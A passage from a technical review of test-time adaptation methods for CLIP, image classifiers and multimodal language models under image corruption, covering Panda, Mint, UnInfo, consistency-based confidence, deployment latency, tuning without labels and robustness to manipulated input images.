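The score for class $c$ becomes $v_i\cdot t_c-\beta\,\bar n\cdot t_c$, which subtracts more from classes that the scrambled images resemble more. Suppose a noisy picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.27 to "frog" and 0.26 to "dog", and the scrambled images have an average similarity of 0.26 to "frog" and 0.22 to "dog". With $\beta=0.5$, the scores become $0.27-0.13=0.14$ for "frog" and $0.26-0.11=0.15$ for "dog", which corrects the prediction.

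Deng and colleagues analyse a simple case with two classes and one feature. The feature is the sum of a useful part with standard deviation 1, whose sign gives the class, and an independent corruption part with standard deviation $s$. Both are Gaussian with mean zero. Using the feature's sign to predict the class is right with probability

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac1s$$

Subtracting $\beta n$, where $n$ has the same standard deviation as the corruption part and a correlation of $r$ with it, replaces $s$ with $s\sqrt{1-r^2+(\beta-r)^2}$. The best choice is $\beta=r$, which raises accuracy from 75% to 83% if $s=1$ and $r=0.8$. If $\beta$ is more than twice $r$, the subtraction lowers accuracy. Panda subtracts the same vector from every image in the batch, so it can remove only the damage those images share.

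The table gives accuracy in per cent at severity 5, with ViT-B/32 for the CIFAR sets and ViT-B/16 for ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 59.0 | 31.8 | 24.5 |
| TPT | 62.2 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| Panda | 61.6 | 33.4 | 26.2 |
| TPT with Panda | 63.5 | 34.3 | 27.1 |
| Tent | 62.8 | 35.7 | 25.3 |
| Tent with Panda | 71.1 | 38.4 | 28.2 |

Deng and colleagues compare Panda directly with view-based methods and report 71.1%, 38.4% and 28.2% for it, but these figures are for Panda combined with Tent. Panda alone beats TPT on two datasets and does worse than TPT on CIFAR-10-C.

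Panda is more convincing as an addition to other methods. It improved all nine methods that Deng and colleagues tried, on all three datasets, and it helped Tent most on CIFAR-10-C, the easier of the two CIFAR datasets. On Gaussian noise, Tent's bias grew as it adapted until the model collapsed, but with Panda the bias stayed low and accuracy held up.

Panda processes 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 18 seconds, one second more than the unadapted model, while TPT takes over 22 minutes. But Panda needs a batch of images. Scrambling the patches of each image separately worked clearly worse, and images with different corruptions in the same batch would presumably have less in common to subtract.

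### Mint: separating the classes

Bao and colleagues found that corruption makes CLIP's image vectors more alike, whatever the images show. They measured how far apart the classes are by the between-class variance, which is the average squared distance of each class's mean vector from the overall mean. This variance had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy across the clean images and all 75 corrupted conditions of CIFAR-100-C.

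Their explanation is that every vector has length one, so the traces of corruption take up room that the class information would otherwise have. In their simplified model with two classes, the between-class variance is

$$V=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+d+s^2\left(\|\delta\|^2+n\right)}$$

where $\|\mu\|^2$ is the strength of the class information and $d$ that of irrelevant content such as the background. Corruption of severity $s$ adds a shift $\delta$ common to all images and random noise of strength $n$. If $\|\mu\|^2=d=1$, the variance is 0.5 on clean images. If $s=1$ and the two corruption terms add up to 2, it falls to 0.25.

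Mint tries to push the classes apart again. For each batch, usually of 20 images, it does the following:

1. It predicts a class for each image and updates a running mean of the vectors for each predicted class, as well as one for all images.
2. It computes the gradient that moves each image's vector away from the overall mean and towards its class mean.
3. It averages this gradient with those of all earlier batches and takes one step on the image encoder's layer-normalisation parameters.
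4. It classifies the batch using text vectors mixed with the running class means, which get more weight as more images arrive.
5. It restores the encoder's weights but keeps the running means and the average gradient.

Step 5 is a useful compromise between MEMO's full reset and a continual update. Mint also resets its Adam optimiser. Adam's first step moves each parameter by about the learning rate, so Mint's parameters stay within about 0.007 of their source values (0.015 on the largest network). However, wrong predictions can still distort the running means.

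Mint reaches 71.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 44.1% on CIFAR-100-C and 47.0% on ImageNet-C, using the same networks and datasets as Bao and colleagues' TPT comparison. The best earlier method, WATT-S, reaches 67.1%, 41.9% and 43.9%. Mint loses at most 1.2 points when images arrive one at a time. It processes 10,000 CIFAR-100-C images in 67 seconds, about a twentieth of TPT's time, while WATT-S takes 50 minutes. Low contrast is again an exception, with view averaging reaching 81.2% on CIFAR-10-C and Mint 76.9%.

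These results are compatible with Shu and colleagues' finding that the image encoder is the worst part to train. They trained the whole encoder on one uncorrupted image at a time, whereas Mint trains a few parameters and averages over many images.

### Uniformity First: keeping the features spread out

Adachi and colleagues measure the same crowding differently, by averaging $\exp(-\|z_1-z_2\|^2)$ over pairs of image vectors. The average is 1 if all the vectors are identical, and the value for two vectors at right angles is 0.14. For their CLIP model, the average rises from 0.51 on clean ImageNet to 0.72 on ImageNet-C, and to 0.86 on images with Gaussian noise. If all pairs were equally far apart, their cosine similarity would be 0.67 on clean images and 0.92 on those with Gaussian noise.

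Their method, UnInfo, trains small adapters in the image encoder's attention layers. Its loss combines entropy, the logarithm of the crowding measure and the cross-entropy with a slow teacher like CoTTA's:

$$L = w\,L_{\text{ent}}+\frac1w\,L_{\text{unif}}+L_{\text{teacher}},\qquad w=e^{I-3}$$

Here $I$ is the entropy of the batch's average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. MEMO's loss penalises this quantity across views of one image, but across different images a high value is good because it means the predictions are varied and confident. If $I=2$, entropy gets a weight of 0.37 and crowding a weight of 2.7. If $I=4$, the weights are swapped. UnInfo therefore spreads the features out first and makes the predictions more confident later.

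On ImageNet-C at severity 5, UnInfo raises a ViT-B/16's accuracy from 23.1% to 27.1%. Adachi and colleagues also tested parts of the loss:

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.2 |
| Entropy and teacher | 25.5 |
| Entropy, teacher and crowding, fixed weights | 26.1 |
| Full UnInfo | 27.1 |
| Maximising $I$, with teacher | 26.8 |

The teacher prevents the collapse and accounts for more than half of the gain. Spreading the features out has little advantage over the simpler goal of maximising $I$, since the 0.3-point difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

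Mint has a higher average in the same comparison, 29.1%, but it lowers accuracy on defocus blur from 28.3% to 24.9%, while UnInfo raises it to 31.5%. UnInfo raises average accuracy on every corruption, though its 1.5-point gain on Gaussian noise is smaller than the variation between runs. It also slightly raises accuracy on clean images, from 67.0% to 67.8%. Adachi and colleagues chose UnInfo's settings on four of the fifteen test corruptions, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. UnInfo takes more computation than Panda's subtraction because it needs gradients through the image encoder and a second pass for the teacher.

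### Statistics matching in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers questions about images with text. Its vision encoder turns the patches of an image into vectors, and a projector converts these into visual tokens, which the language model can process like words. The language model takes all of these tokens as input along with the question, whereas CLIP condenses the image into one vector.

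Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether statistics matching can help multimodal language models with corrupted images. They tested three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on RealWorldQA, a set of 765 multiple-choice questions about real scenes, after applying the usual fifteen corruptions at severity 5 to the images. They kept all weights frozen and, at six or seven points in the vision encoder and projector, shifted and rescaled the features at each image position to match the mean and standard deviation from clean images. They tried both making the full correction at every point and weighting the corrections by how far the statistics had shifted, as PEA does.

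| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Full correction | Weighted correction | Loss recovered by weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 62.5 | 54.4 | +0.8 | +1.0 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6 | 53.3 | −1.7 | +1.1 | 9% |
| Ovis2-4B | 69.4 | 59.0 | +1.6 | +1.6 | 15% |

The weighted correction recovers little, and mostly on corruptions that affect the whole picture smoothly. Averaged over the three models, it gains 5.7 points on low contrast, 3.2 on defocus blur and 2.6 on fog, but loses 1.1 on JPEG compression. PEA showed a similar pattern in ordinary classifiers.

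The same kind of correction works well for a simpler task. Piórczyński and colleagues averaged the projector's output over all the tokens of an image and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the averages to recognise five types of scene. Corruption lowered the probe's accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%, and matching the statistics of the averaged vectors raised it to 84.0%. Applying the correction to each visual token at the same place in the model recovered only between −4% and 4% of the performance lost to corruption on RealWorldQA.

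They attribute the contrast to averaging and to the difference between a linear probe and a language model. Some of it may also come from the tasks, since telling a night drive from a residential street requires much less detail than answering a question about a particular sign or car.

### Why a shared correction fails

Direct measurements of how corruption moves the tokens support their explanation better. Let $\delta_{it}$ be the shift of token $t$ in image $i$, with $N$ images of $T$ tokens each. Let $\mu$ be the average of all the shifts, $\mu_t$ the average at position $t$, and $m_i$ the average within image $i$. The total squared shift then splits exactly into four parts:

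$$\sum_{i,t}\|\delta_{it}\|^2 = NT\|\mu\|^2 + N\sum_t\|\mu_t-\mu\|^2 + T\sum_i\|m_i-\mu\|^2 + \sum_{i,t}\|\delta_{it}-\mu_t-m_i+\mu\|^2$$

Subtracting one vector from every token can remove only the part of the shift that all tokens share. Using a separate vector for each position also removes the part that depends on position, and using a separate vector for each image removes the part that depends on the image. The remaining part varies from token to token within an image, and it made up most of the shift at every layer that Piórczyński and colleagues examined.

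Averaging token features can hide errors in individual tokens. Suppose two images have two tokens each, with one feature per token. Corruption shifts the tokens by 3 and −1 in the first image and by −1 and 3 in the second. The average shift is 1 in both images, so subtracting 1 from every token removes the shift from both averages. But the individual tokens are still off by 2, −2, −2 and 2, and the total squared shift has fallen only from 20 to 16.

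This also helps explain why subtracting a single vector can help CLIP. In the averaged vectors, the shift common to all images was the largest part at almost every layer. The language model receives the separate tokens, so anything that averaging would cancel can still affect it.

A more flexible correction recovered only part of the loss. Piórczyński and colleagues trained a two-layer network on pairs of clean and corrupted tokens from 500 images and tested it on the other 265. A test-time method would not have these pairs. Even at the best layer, the network gained only 0.5, 3.3 and 2.5 points on the three models, or 9%, 21% and 24% of the points lost to corruption. It processes one token at a time, so it can't use the rest of the image to infer what a damaged patch should look like.

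The vision encoder is nevertheless a suitable place to intervene. In a test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with Gaussian noise, moving each token partway to its clean value improved the answers roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and moving it all the way restored clean accuracy. Restoring a small part of the image isn't enough, however, since recovering half of the lost accuracy required clean values for about a third of the patches.

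### Consistency across views for multimodal models

These experiments test only corrections that do not depend on the individual image. None of the corrections updates weights or compares several views of an image. The models are also small, their language models come from one family, and all the questions come from one benchmark.

There are two reasons to doubt that entropy minimisation would do better. First, Piórczyński and colleagues compared random correct answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B with random wrong ones, and found that the model was more confident in the correct answer 68% of the time on clean images but only 59% with Gaussian noise, where chance is 50%. Second, they argue that answer A means something different in every question, so the model learns nothing lasting from repeated evidence about A. This second objection applies less to a consistency loss, which would compare answers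 to the same question about two views of one image.

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, come closest to such a method. They give a small multimodal model several altered versions of the same input and average its probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word. The model adds the most likely token to a single shared answer, then continues from that answer for every version. For example, if it gives "green" 60% and "red" 40% for the colour of a traffic light in one version, and 30% and 70% in another, the averages are 45% and 55%, so it adds "red". A variant of the method trains the model on the combined answers, using them as pseudo-labels.

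Kaya and colleagues designed the method to improve small models in general and did not test it on the common corruptions. The averaging version has the same weakness that Deng and colleagues found in CLIP, because every altered copy of a foggy image still contains the fog. The training version could in principle do more than apply a shared correction. If it updated the vision encoder's attention layers, which combine information from different patches, it could learn to repair each token using the rest of the image. Piórczyński and colleagues also suggest learning such repairs through consistency across views, but leave open whether this can work without pairs of clean and corrupted images.

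## Tests under deployment conditions

If predictions that agree across views are usually right, a deployed system could use agreement to choose which predictions to accept and which images to learn from.

### Does agreement indicate a correct prediction?

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared agreement with a simpler signal, the probability a model assigns to its top class. They altered each image in six mild ways: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages the share of altered copies that keep the original label and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six copies keep the label and the average change in confidence is 0.1, the score is $(0.83+0.90)/2\approx0.87$.

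The table shows the percentage of the time that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one on clean images. Chance is 50%.

| Models | Top-class probability | Consistency score | Label agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with a new final layer | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.0 |
| Vision transformers with a new final layer | 89.1 | 85.5 | 70.7 |
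| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 78.1 |

The consistency score does worse than ordinary confidence in every row, and on the convolutional networks it takes 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label agreement is no better than chance (50.8%). Augmented views can still help if the system averages their probabilities instead of counting how many agree. On the CIFAR-10 networks, confidence averaged over flipped and slightly shifted copies scored 93.9%, compared with 92.0% for confidence from a single image.

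Kalita and Singh explain the weak result with a short inequality. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest class scores before the softmax, and let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes that an alteration makes to all the scores. The label can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|$$

Suppose a model scores a picture of a dog 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", a margin of 3. An augmentation that lowers the "cat" score by 1 and raises the "dog" score by 1 narrows the margin to 1, so the model still labels the picture "cat". The model gives all such copies the same wrong label, because agreement depends on the size of the margin and how much the scores change, not on whether the top class is correct.

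On clean images, wrong predictions moved hardly more than right ones with the same margin, so agreement added little information beyond the margin. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement identified the correct prediction only 51.5% of the time.

### Consistently wrong

Retinal scans provide a clear example of stable errors. A ResNet-18 classified only 62.9% of the test scans correctly but kept its label on 91.3% of the altered copies (about 90% without the rotation, which had no effect on these tiny images). Scans showing drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images and 25% of the test images, and the model recognised only 12% of those in the test set. Its wrong answers on the drusen scans were as stable as its other answers.

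To test whether rare classes cause stable errors, Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the training images for two CIFAR-10 classes. The model's accuracy on those classes fell from 77% to 9%, but it kept its label on 82% of the altered copies, down from 87%. Adjusting the retinal models' scores for the true class frequencies raised the average share of drusen they recognised from 14% to 53%. A consistency loss can't correct these errors in a comparable way because the model's predictions already agree across views.

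Corruption can make agreement across augmented views more informative. On 14 networks tested on CIFAR-10-C, the consistency score did slightly worse than top-class probability overall (82.8% against 83.5%), but on noise it beat the margin by 5 to 11 points. On noisy images, the networks' average confidence was 38 points above their accuracy. Blurring was the most useful check for these images, identifying the correct prediction 87.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

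### Agreement after adaptation

These tests used fixed models. Adapting a model to make its predictions agree across views can raise agreement without improving accuracy, and a collapsed model gives the same prediction for every view. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed SICL, a confidence estimate intended to correct for this.

SICL alters features in an early layer instead of pixels. It treats each channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the image's style, and the standardised values $(f-\mu)/\sigma$ as its content. In a channel with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, a value of 6 is one standard deviation above the mean. If SICL changes the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 3, the value becomes 8, which is still one standard deviation above the mean.

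SICL makes 20 copies with altered style and 20 with altered content, and finds the share of each that keeps the original label. Its confidence is

$$\text{agreement}_{\text{style}}\times\left(1-\text{agreement}_{\text{content}}\right)$$

If 18 of the 20 style copies and 2 of the 20 content copies keep the label, the confidence is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. A collapsed model predicts the same label for all 40 copies, so its confidence is $1\times0=0$. But an easy image can also keep its label when its content changes slightly. If all the style copies and 60% of the content copies keep the label, SICL gives a confidence of only 0.4, even if the prediction is correct.

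Nam and colleagues applied SICL to five adaptation methods, including Tent and EATA, and compared it with four other calibration methods. SICL had the lowest calibration error in 63 of 72 settings. They report an average improvement of 13 points, but this average includes a baseline with errors of almost 50% on some streams. SICL's average error was 2.5 to 8.3 points lower than that of the best alternative for each dataset and type of stream.

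The lower calibration error that Nam and colleagues report for SICL doesn't contradict Kalita and Singh's negative result, because calibration error doesn't measure how well a score separates right from wrong predictions. A model that is right 77% of the time and assigns 77% confidence to every image has zero calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to identify its mistakes. Nam and colleagues don't report higher accuracy, so it remains unclear whether SICL would help an adaptation method choose better images to learn from.

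### When images of one class arrive together

Most benchmarks shuffle their images, but a camera in a harbour may record little except ships for hours. In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Tent on ImageNet-C streams with different amounts of correlation between neighbouring images. They generated the streams with a Dirichlet distribution, the usual way to make images of the same class arrive together. A smaller value of the distribution's parameter $\beta$ gives stronger correlation.

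| Order of images | Alignment | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.171 | +14.66 | 15 of 15 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.157 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 0.090 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 |
| $\beta=0.001$ | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 of 15 |

Alignment measures whether Tent's updates point in a useful direction. If $g_{\text{ent}}$ is the gradient of the entropy and $g_{\text{true}}$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy with the true labels, it is

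$$\tilde\alpha=\frac{g_{\text{ent}}\cdot g_{\text{true}}}{\|g_{\text{true}}\|^2}$$

Divide the dot product of the true-loss gradient $g_{\text{true}}$ and the entropy gradient $g_{\text{ent}}$ by $\|g_{\text{true}}\|^2$. If the result is positive, a small gradient step on the entropy lowers the true loss, and if it is negative, the step raises it. For $g_{\text{true}}=(3,4)$ and $g_{\text{ent}}=(2,1)$, the result is $10/25=0.4$. The sign has the same meaning for the dot product that Sun and colleagues used to study rotation training, and both measures require labels.

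On ImageNet-C, alignment falls along with the gains, but this pattern does not hold across datasets. CIFAR-100-C has an alignment of 0.705 and a gain of 14.1 points, while CIFAR-10-C has an alignment of 0.066 and a gain of 23.0 points. This is partly because the measure depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions. Tent's gains also include the benefit of new normalisation statistics, which involve no gradient.

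Those statistics may explain part of the harm too. If a feature averages 3 for dogs and 1 for cats, its mean in a balanced batch is 2, and normalisation leaves dogs above zero and cats below it. In a batch of only dogs the mean is 3, so normalisation moves the average dog to zero and removes the evidence that distinguished it from a cat. Tent did improve accuracy on the class-sorted stream in the ZeroSiam experiments, where the network was a vision transformer without batch normalisation. The streams and source models differ, but this suggests class order does less damage when the network doesn't normalise over the batch.

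Zhou and colleagues also derive how long a model needs to recover after the images change. For a batch of $B$ images and a target excess loss of $\epsilon$, the number of updates grows roughly as

$$\frac{C}{B\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon},\qquad C=1+\frac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the alignment strength and $\varrho$ describes how slowly the correlation between images fades. With $\varrho=0.25$, $C$ is 5, so a batch of 64 correlated images is worth about 13 independent ones. Halving the alignment makes recovery take four times as long. In a simulation with one parameter, recovery took 19 updates at an alignment of 0.2, 77 at 0.1 and 322 at 0.05.

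The derivation assumes that the alignment is positive and that the unsupervised loss is strongly convex near the source weights. Neither assumption has to hold for a deep network, so the formula is more useful for understanding how the factors interact than for predicting recovery time.

All of Zhou and colleagues' benchmark results are for entropy minimisation. A consistency loss has a different gradient, which could be better or worse aligned on class-ordered streams. MEMO adapts to each image separately and then resets, so the order can't affect it. Contrastive losses may work less well, because in a batch of ships they would push the ships away from each other, unless a safeguard like AdaContrast's pseudo-label check prevents this.

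### What extra views and backward passes cost

Consistency methods usually need extra time to process altered copies and take a gradient step. In *Tempora*, Sreeram and colleagues measured three methods related to consistency: SPA, ZeroSiam and CMF (continual momentum filtering). CMF combines an entropy-like loss with a consistency loss on an altered copy, and keeps pulling its weights back towards the source model. Sreeram and colleagues left out MEMO because it is so slow, and mentioned CoTTA and TTT++ without testing them.

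They scored the methods in three ways:

- **Fixed arrival rate.** A new batch arrives at regular intervals, and the system loses any batch it is too busy to accept. Lost batches count as wrong.
- **Waiting penalty.** The system answers every batch, but a correct answer is worth less the longer the user waits.
- **Total budget.** The method can spend a fixed amount of extra time on adaptation. The model then stops adapting and classifies the remaining images.

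The table gives results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with batches of 64 on one graphics card. The last four columns are percentages. In the fixed-rate test, batches arrive about every 105 ms. In the second test, answers lose half their value after a wait of 200 ms. The total budget is 40 seconds per corruption. ETA is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the source weights.

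| Method | Time per batch (ms) | No time limit | Fixed arrival rate | Waiting penalty | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 99 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| NEO | 99 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Tent | 231 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 25.8 | 59.5 |
| ETA | 230 | 68.4 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 68.1 |
| ZeroSiam | 332 | 67.8 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 66.7 |
| CMF | 368 | 69.0 | 18.8 | 18.4 | 67.5 |
| SPA | 588 | 70.1 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 68.5 |

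SPA has the highest accuracy without a time limit and the lowest score in both tests that penalise delay. At the fixed arrival rate, it accepts only 18.2% of the batches and classifies 67.1% of those images correctly, which gives a score of $0.182\times67.1\approx12.2$. Even with perfect predictions, it would have scored 18.2, far below the unadapted model's score.

Most of the delay comes from the update that follows the prediction. All these methods return predictions in about 100 ms, and the update takes another 132 ms for Tent and 490 ms for SPA, which trains on two altered copies of each image. Skipping unreliable images doesn't save time in ETA's implementation, because it still computes gradients for the whole batch.

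ZeroSiam may be faster than this table suggests. In its own paper, it computes each image's features once and took the same time as Tent. Sreeram and colleagues describe ZeroSiam as making a second pass through the network, and they measured it as 44% slower than Tent.

The fixed-rate test also makes slow methods look especially bad because the system can't classify a batch without adapting to it. A real system could classify every batch with its current weights and adapt only when it has time. An earlier protocol by Alfarra and colleagues came closer to this by using a second model to classify images while the first was adapting. Sreeram and colleagues modified that protocol to use one model because many small devices can't run two at once.

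The total-budget results are much better for SPA. At its measured speed, 40 seconds of extra time is enough to adapt on about 83 of the 781 batches. SPA then stops training and still averages 68.5%, so about a tenth of the updates give almost nine-tenths of its gain. Stopping early suits a corruption that stays the same, as it does in this test, but a frozen model can't adapt if the corruption changes, for example from fog to snow.

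Stopping early can also fail on networks with batch normalisation. With a one-second limit, CMF, Tent and several other methods had 0.1% accuracy on a ResNet-50 after they stopped adapting. They had discarded the stored source statistics and collected new ones from too few batches. Keeping the source statistics raised ETA's accuracy on impulse noise from 0.5% to 22.7%.

Rankings on the ResNet-50 changed just as much. CMF had the highest average accuracy without a time limit (49.1%), but it came first in only 29 of 240 timed tests and did worse than the unadapted model in 79. At the fixed arrival rate, recomputing the normalisation statistics scored 30.8%, compared with 11.5% for CMF. The times depend on the hardware and the code, so a developer would need to repeat the measurements on the intended device.

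### Batch size and mixed corruptions

Guha Majumdar and Saha tested batches of 32, 128 and 512 images on six CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Results for new statistics and for EATA improved steadily with batch size. Tent's accuracy did not rise steadily, probably because larger batches give better statistics but fewer gradient steps. This link between batch size and the number of steps also complicates TIPI's small-batch results.

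Mixing corruptions in a batch creates another problem for normalisation. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each corruption, but a mean of 1 on foggy images and 5 on noisy ones. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 3 and the variance is $1+2^2=5$. Normalisation then gives foggy images an average of $-0.89$ and noisy ones an average of $+0.89$, instead of centring both at zero. It also divides the differences between images with the same corruption by $\sqrt5\approx2.2$, and those differences may carry the information about the class.

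Guha Majumdar and Saha's long stream doesn't test this case, because each corruption lasts for 32 batches. Nam and colleagues used streams in which corruptions lasted for varying lengths of time. With a ResNet-50, Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was about 77% both on these streams and on one corruption at a time. On CIFAR-100-C, it was 45.7% on the changing streams and 52.7% on one corruption at a time. The effect of changing conditions on accuracy can therefore depend on the dataset, even with the same method and type of network.

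### Choosing settings without labels

A deployed system has no labels with which to choose a learning rate. If researchers choose it using the test labels, they report a gain that the system couldn't have achieved. Suppose an unadapted model has 62% accuracy on both noise and fog, and adaptation gives these results:

| Learning rate | Noise | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 70 | 65 |
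| Medium | 66 | 40 | 53 |
| High | 20 | 74 | 47 |

Choosing the best rate for each corruption gives 66% and 74%, an average gain of 8 points. The best single rate gives a gain of 3 points, but finding it also required labels. Without labels, a poor choice of rate could lose 15 points. Results selected with labels don't show this risk because they leave out every run that collapsed.

Chance inflates the result further. If ten settings are equally good and their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the one that scores highest will look about 0.8 points better than it is. This matters when methods differ by a point or less, as Tent and TIPI do with large batches on the CIFAR sets.

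The effect can be much larger in practice. In Sójka and colleagues' experiments, choosing the learning rate with labels added almost 11 points to the accuracy of CoTTA with a frozen teacher on CIFAR-10-C. Kalita and Singh found a similar problem when they trained a small model to combine confidence and consistency scores. When it was trained on labelled images with the same corruption, the model identified correct predictions on noisy images 13 points better than confidence alone, but the gain was only 0.9 points when it was trained only on clean images.

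Tuning on Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions avoids using the test labels, but the settings that work best on them may not work best on the test corruptions. Using a method's default settings can also fail. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiments, EATA's accuracy differed by only 0.09 points on average from that of recomputing the normalization statistics alone, so its gradient steps had almost no effect. They attribute this to the filter that skips uncertain images, but their settings suggest that the cause was EATA's other filter, which skips images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones.

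That filter skips an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the running average exceeds 0.05. With ten equally common classes, the average settles close to 0.1 for each class, and its similarity to a fully confident prediction is then $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$. Less confident predictions are even more similar to it, so the filter rejects almost every image. With 1,000 classes, the similarity is only $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.03$, and confident predictions pass. A threshold that works on ImageNet can therefore prevent almost all adaptation on CIFAR-10.

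The adaptation loss can keep falling while accuracy collapses, as it did when AdaContrast's pseudo-labels failed at a high learning rate, so it is not a reliable substitute for labels. Fixing the settings in advance and reporting accuracy over a range of learning rates would be more realistic than reporting the best run.

### Manipulated images

When a model adapts on a batch, each image can affect the predictions for the others. An attacker who controls one image could use this to cause errors on the others.

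Batch normalisation is one way an attacker's image can affect the others in its batch. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across nine ordinary images, and the attacker adds an image with a value of 20. The batch mean becomes 2 and the standard deviation about 6.1. Normalisation then shrinks the differences between the ordinary images to about a sixth of their original size, so later layers may be unable to tell them apart.

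The gradient step provides another. In a batch of $n$ images, a small step of size $\eta$ on the attacker's share of the loss changes the true loss on another image by about

$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\;g_{\text{attack}}\cdot g_{\text{other}}$$

where $g_{\text{attack}}$ is the gradient from the manipulated image and $g_{\text{other}}$ is the gradient of the other image's true loss. If the dot product is negative, the other image's loss rises. The attacker can search for pixel changes that make it as negative as possible across many images. Without a reset, the changed weights also affect later batches. MEMO's single-image updates and resets avoid both routes.

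A system could try to detect manipulated images before it adapts to them. Kalita and Singh attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing each colour value by at most 2/255, the same limit that TIPI uses. The attacks made the models confidently wrong, so confidence was higher for a random clean image than for a random attacked one only 37% of the time. The consistency score was higher for the clean image 83% of the time. Measuring how far the features moved distinguished the clean image from the attacked one 91% of the time.

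Kalita and Singh then allowed changes of up to 4/255 and let the attacker optimise for stable predictions as well. When the attacker weighted stability strongly enough, clean images had the higher consistency score only 9% of the time, so the detector did worse than chance. But only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of attacks that ignored the detector. This trade-off may not protect an adapting model, because an image designed to damage predictions on other images doesn't need to be misclassified itself.

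*SAFER* (2026) pools predictions across several views of each image to make adaptation more robust to manipulated inputs. Pooling can help if the manipulation depends on exact pixel values and cropping or blurring the image disrupts it. Suppose a manipulated picture of a dog gets 95% for "cat", but three altered copies each get 30% for "cat" and 70% for "dog". The average of all four is about 46% for "cat" and 54% for "dog", so the pooled prediction is correct and is a better training target.

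Pooling across views is less useful if an attacker knows which augmentations the system uses and designs an image that remains effective after them. It also can't undo damage that reaches every view through shared batch statistics. Limiting how much any one image can change those statistics and the weights would address that problem more directly.
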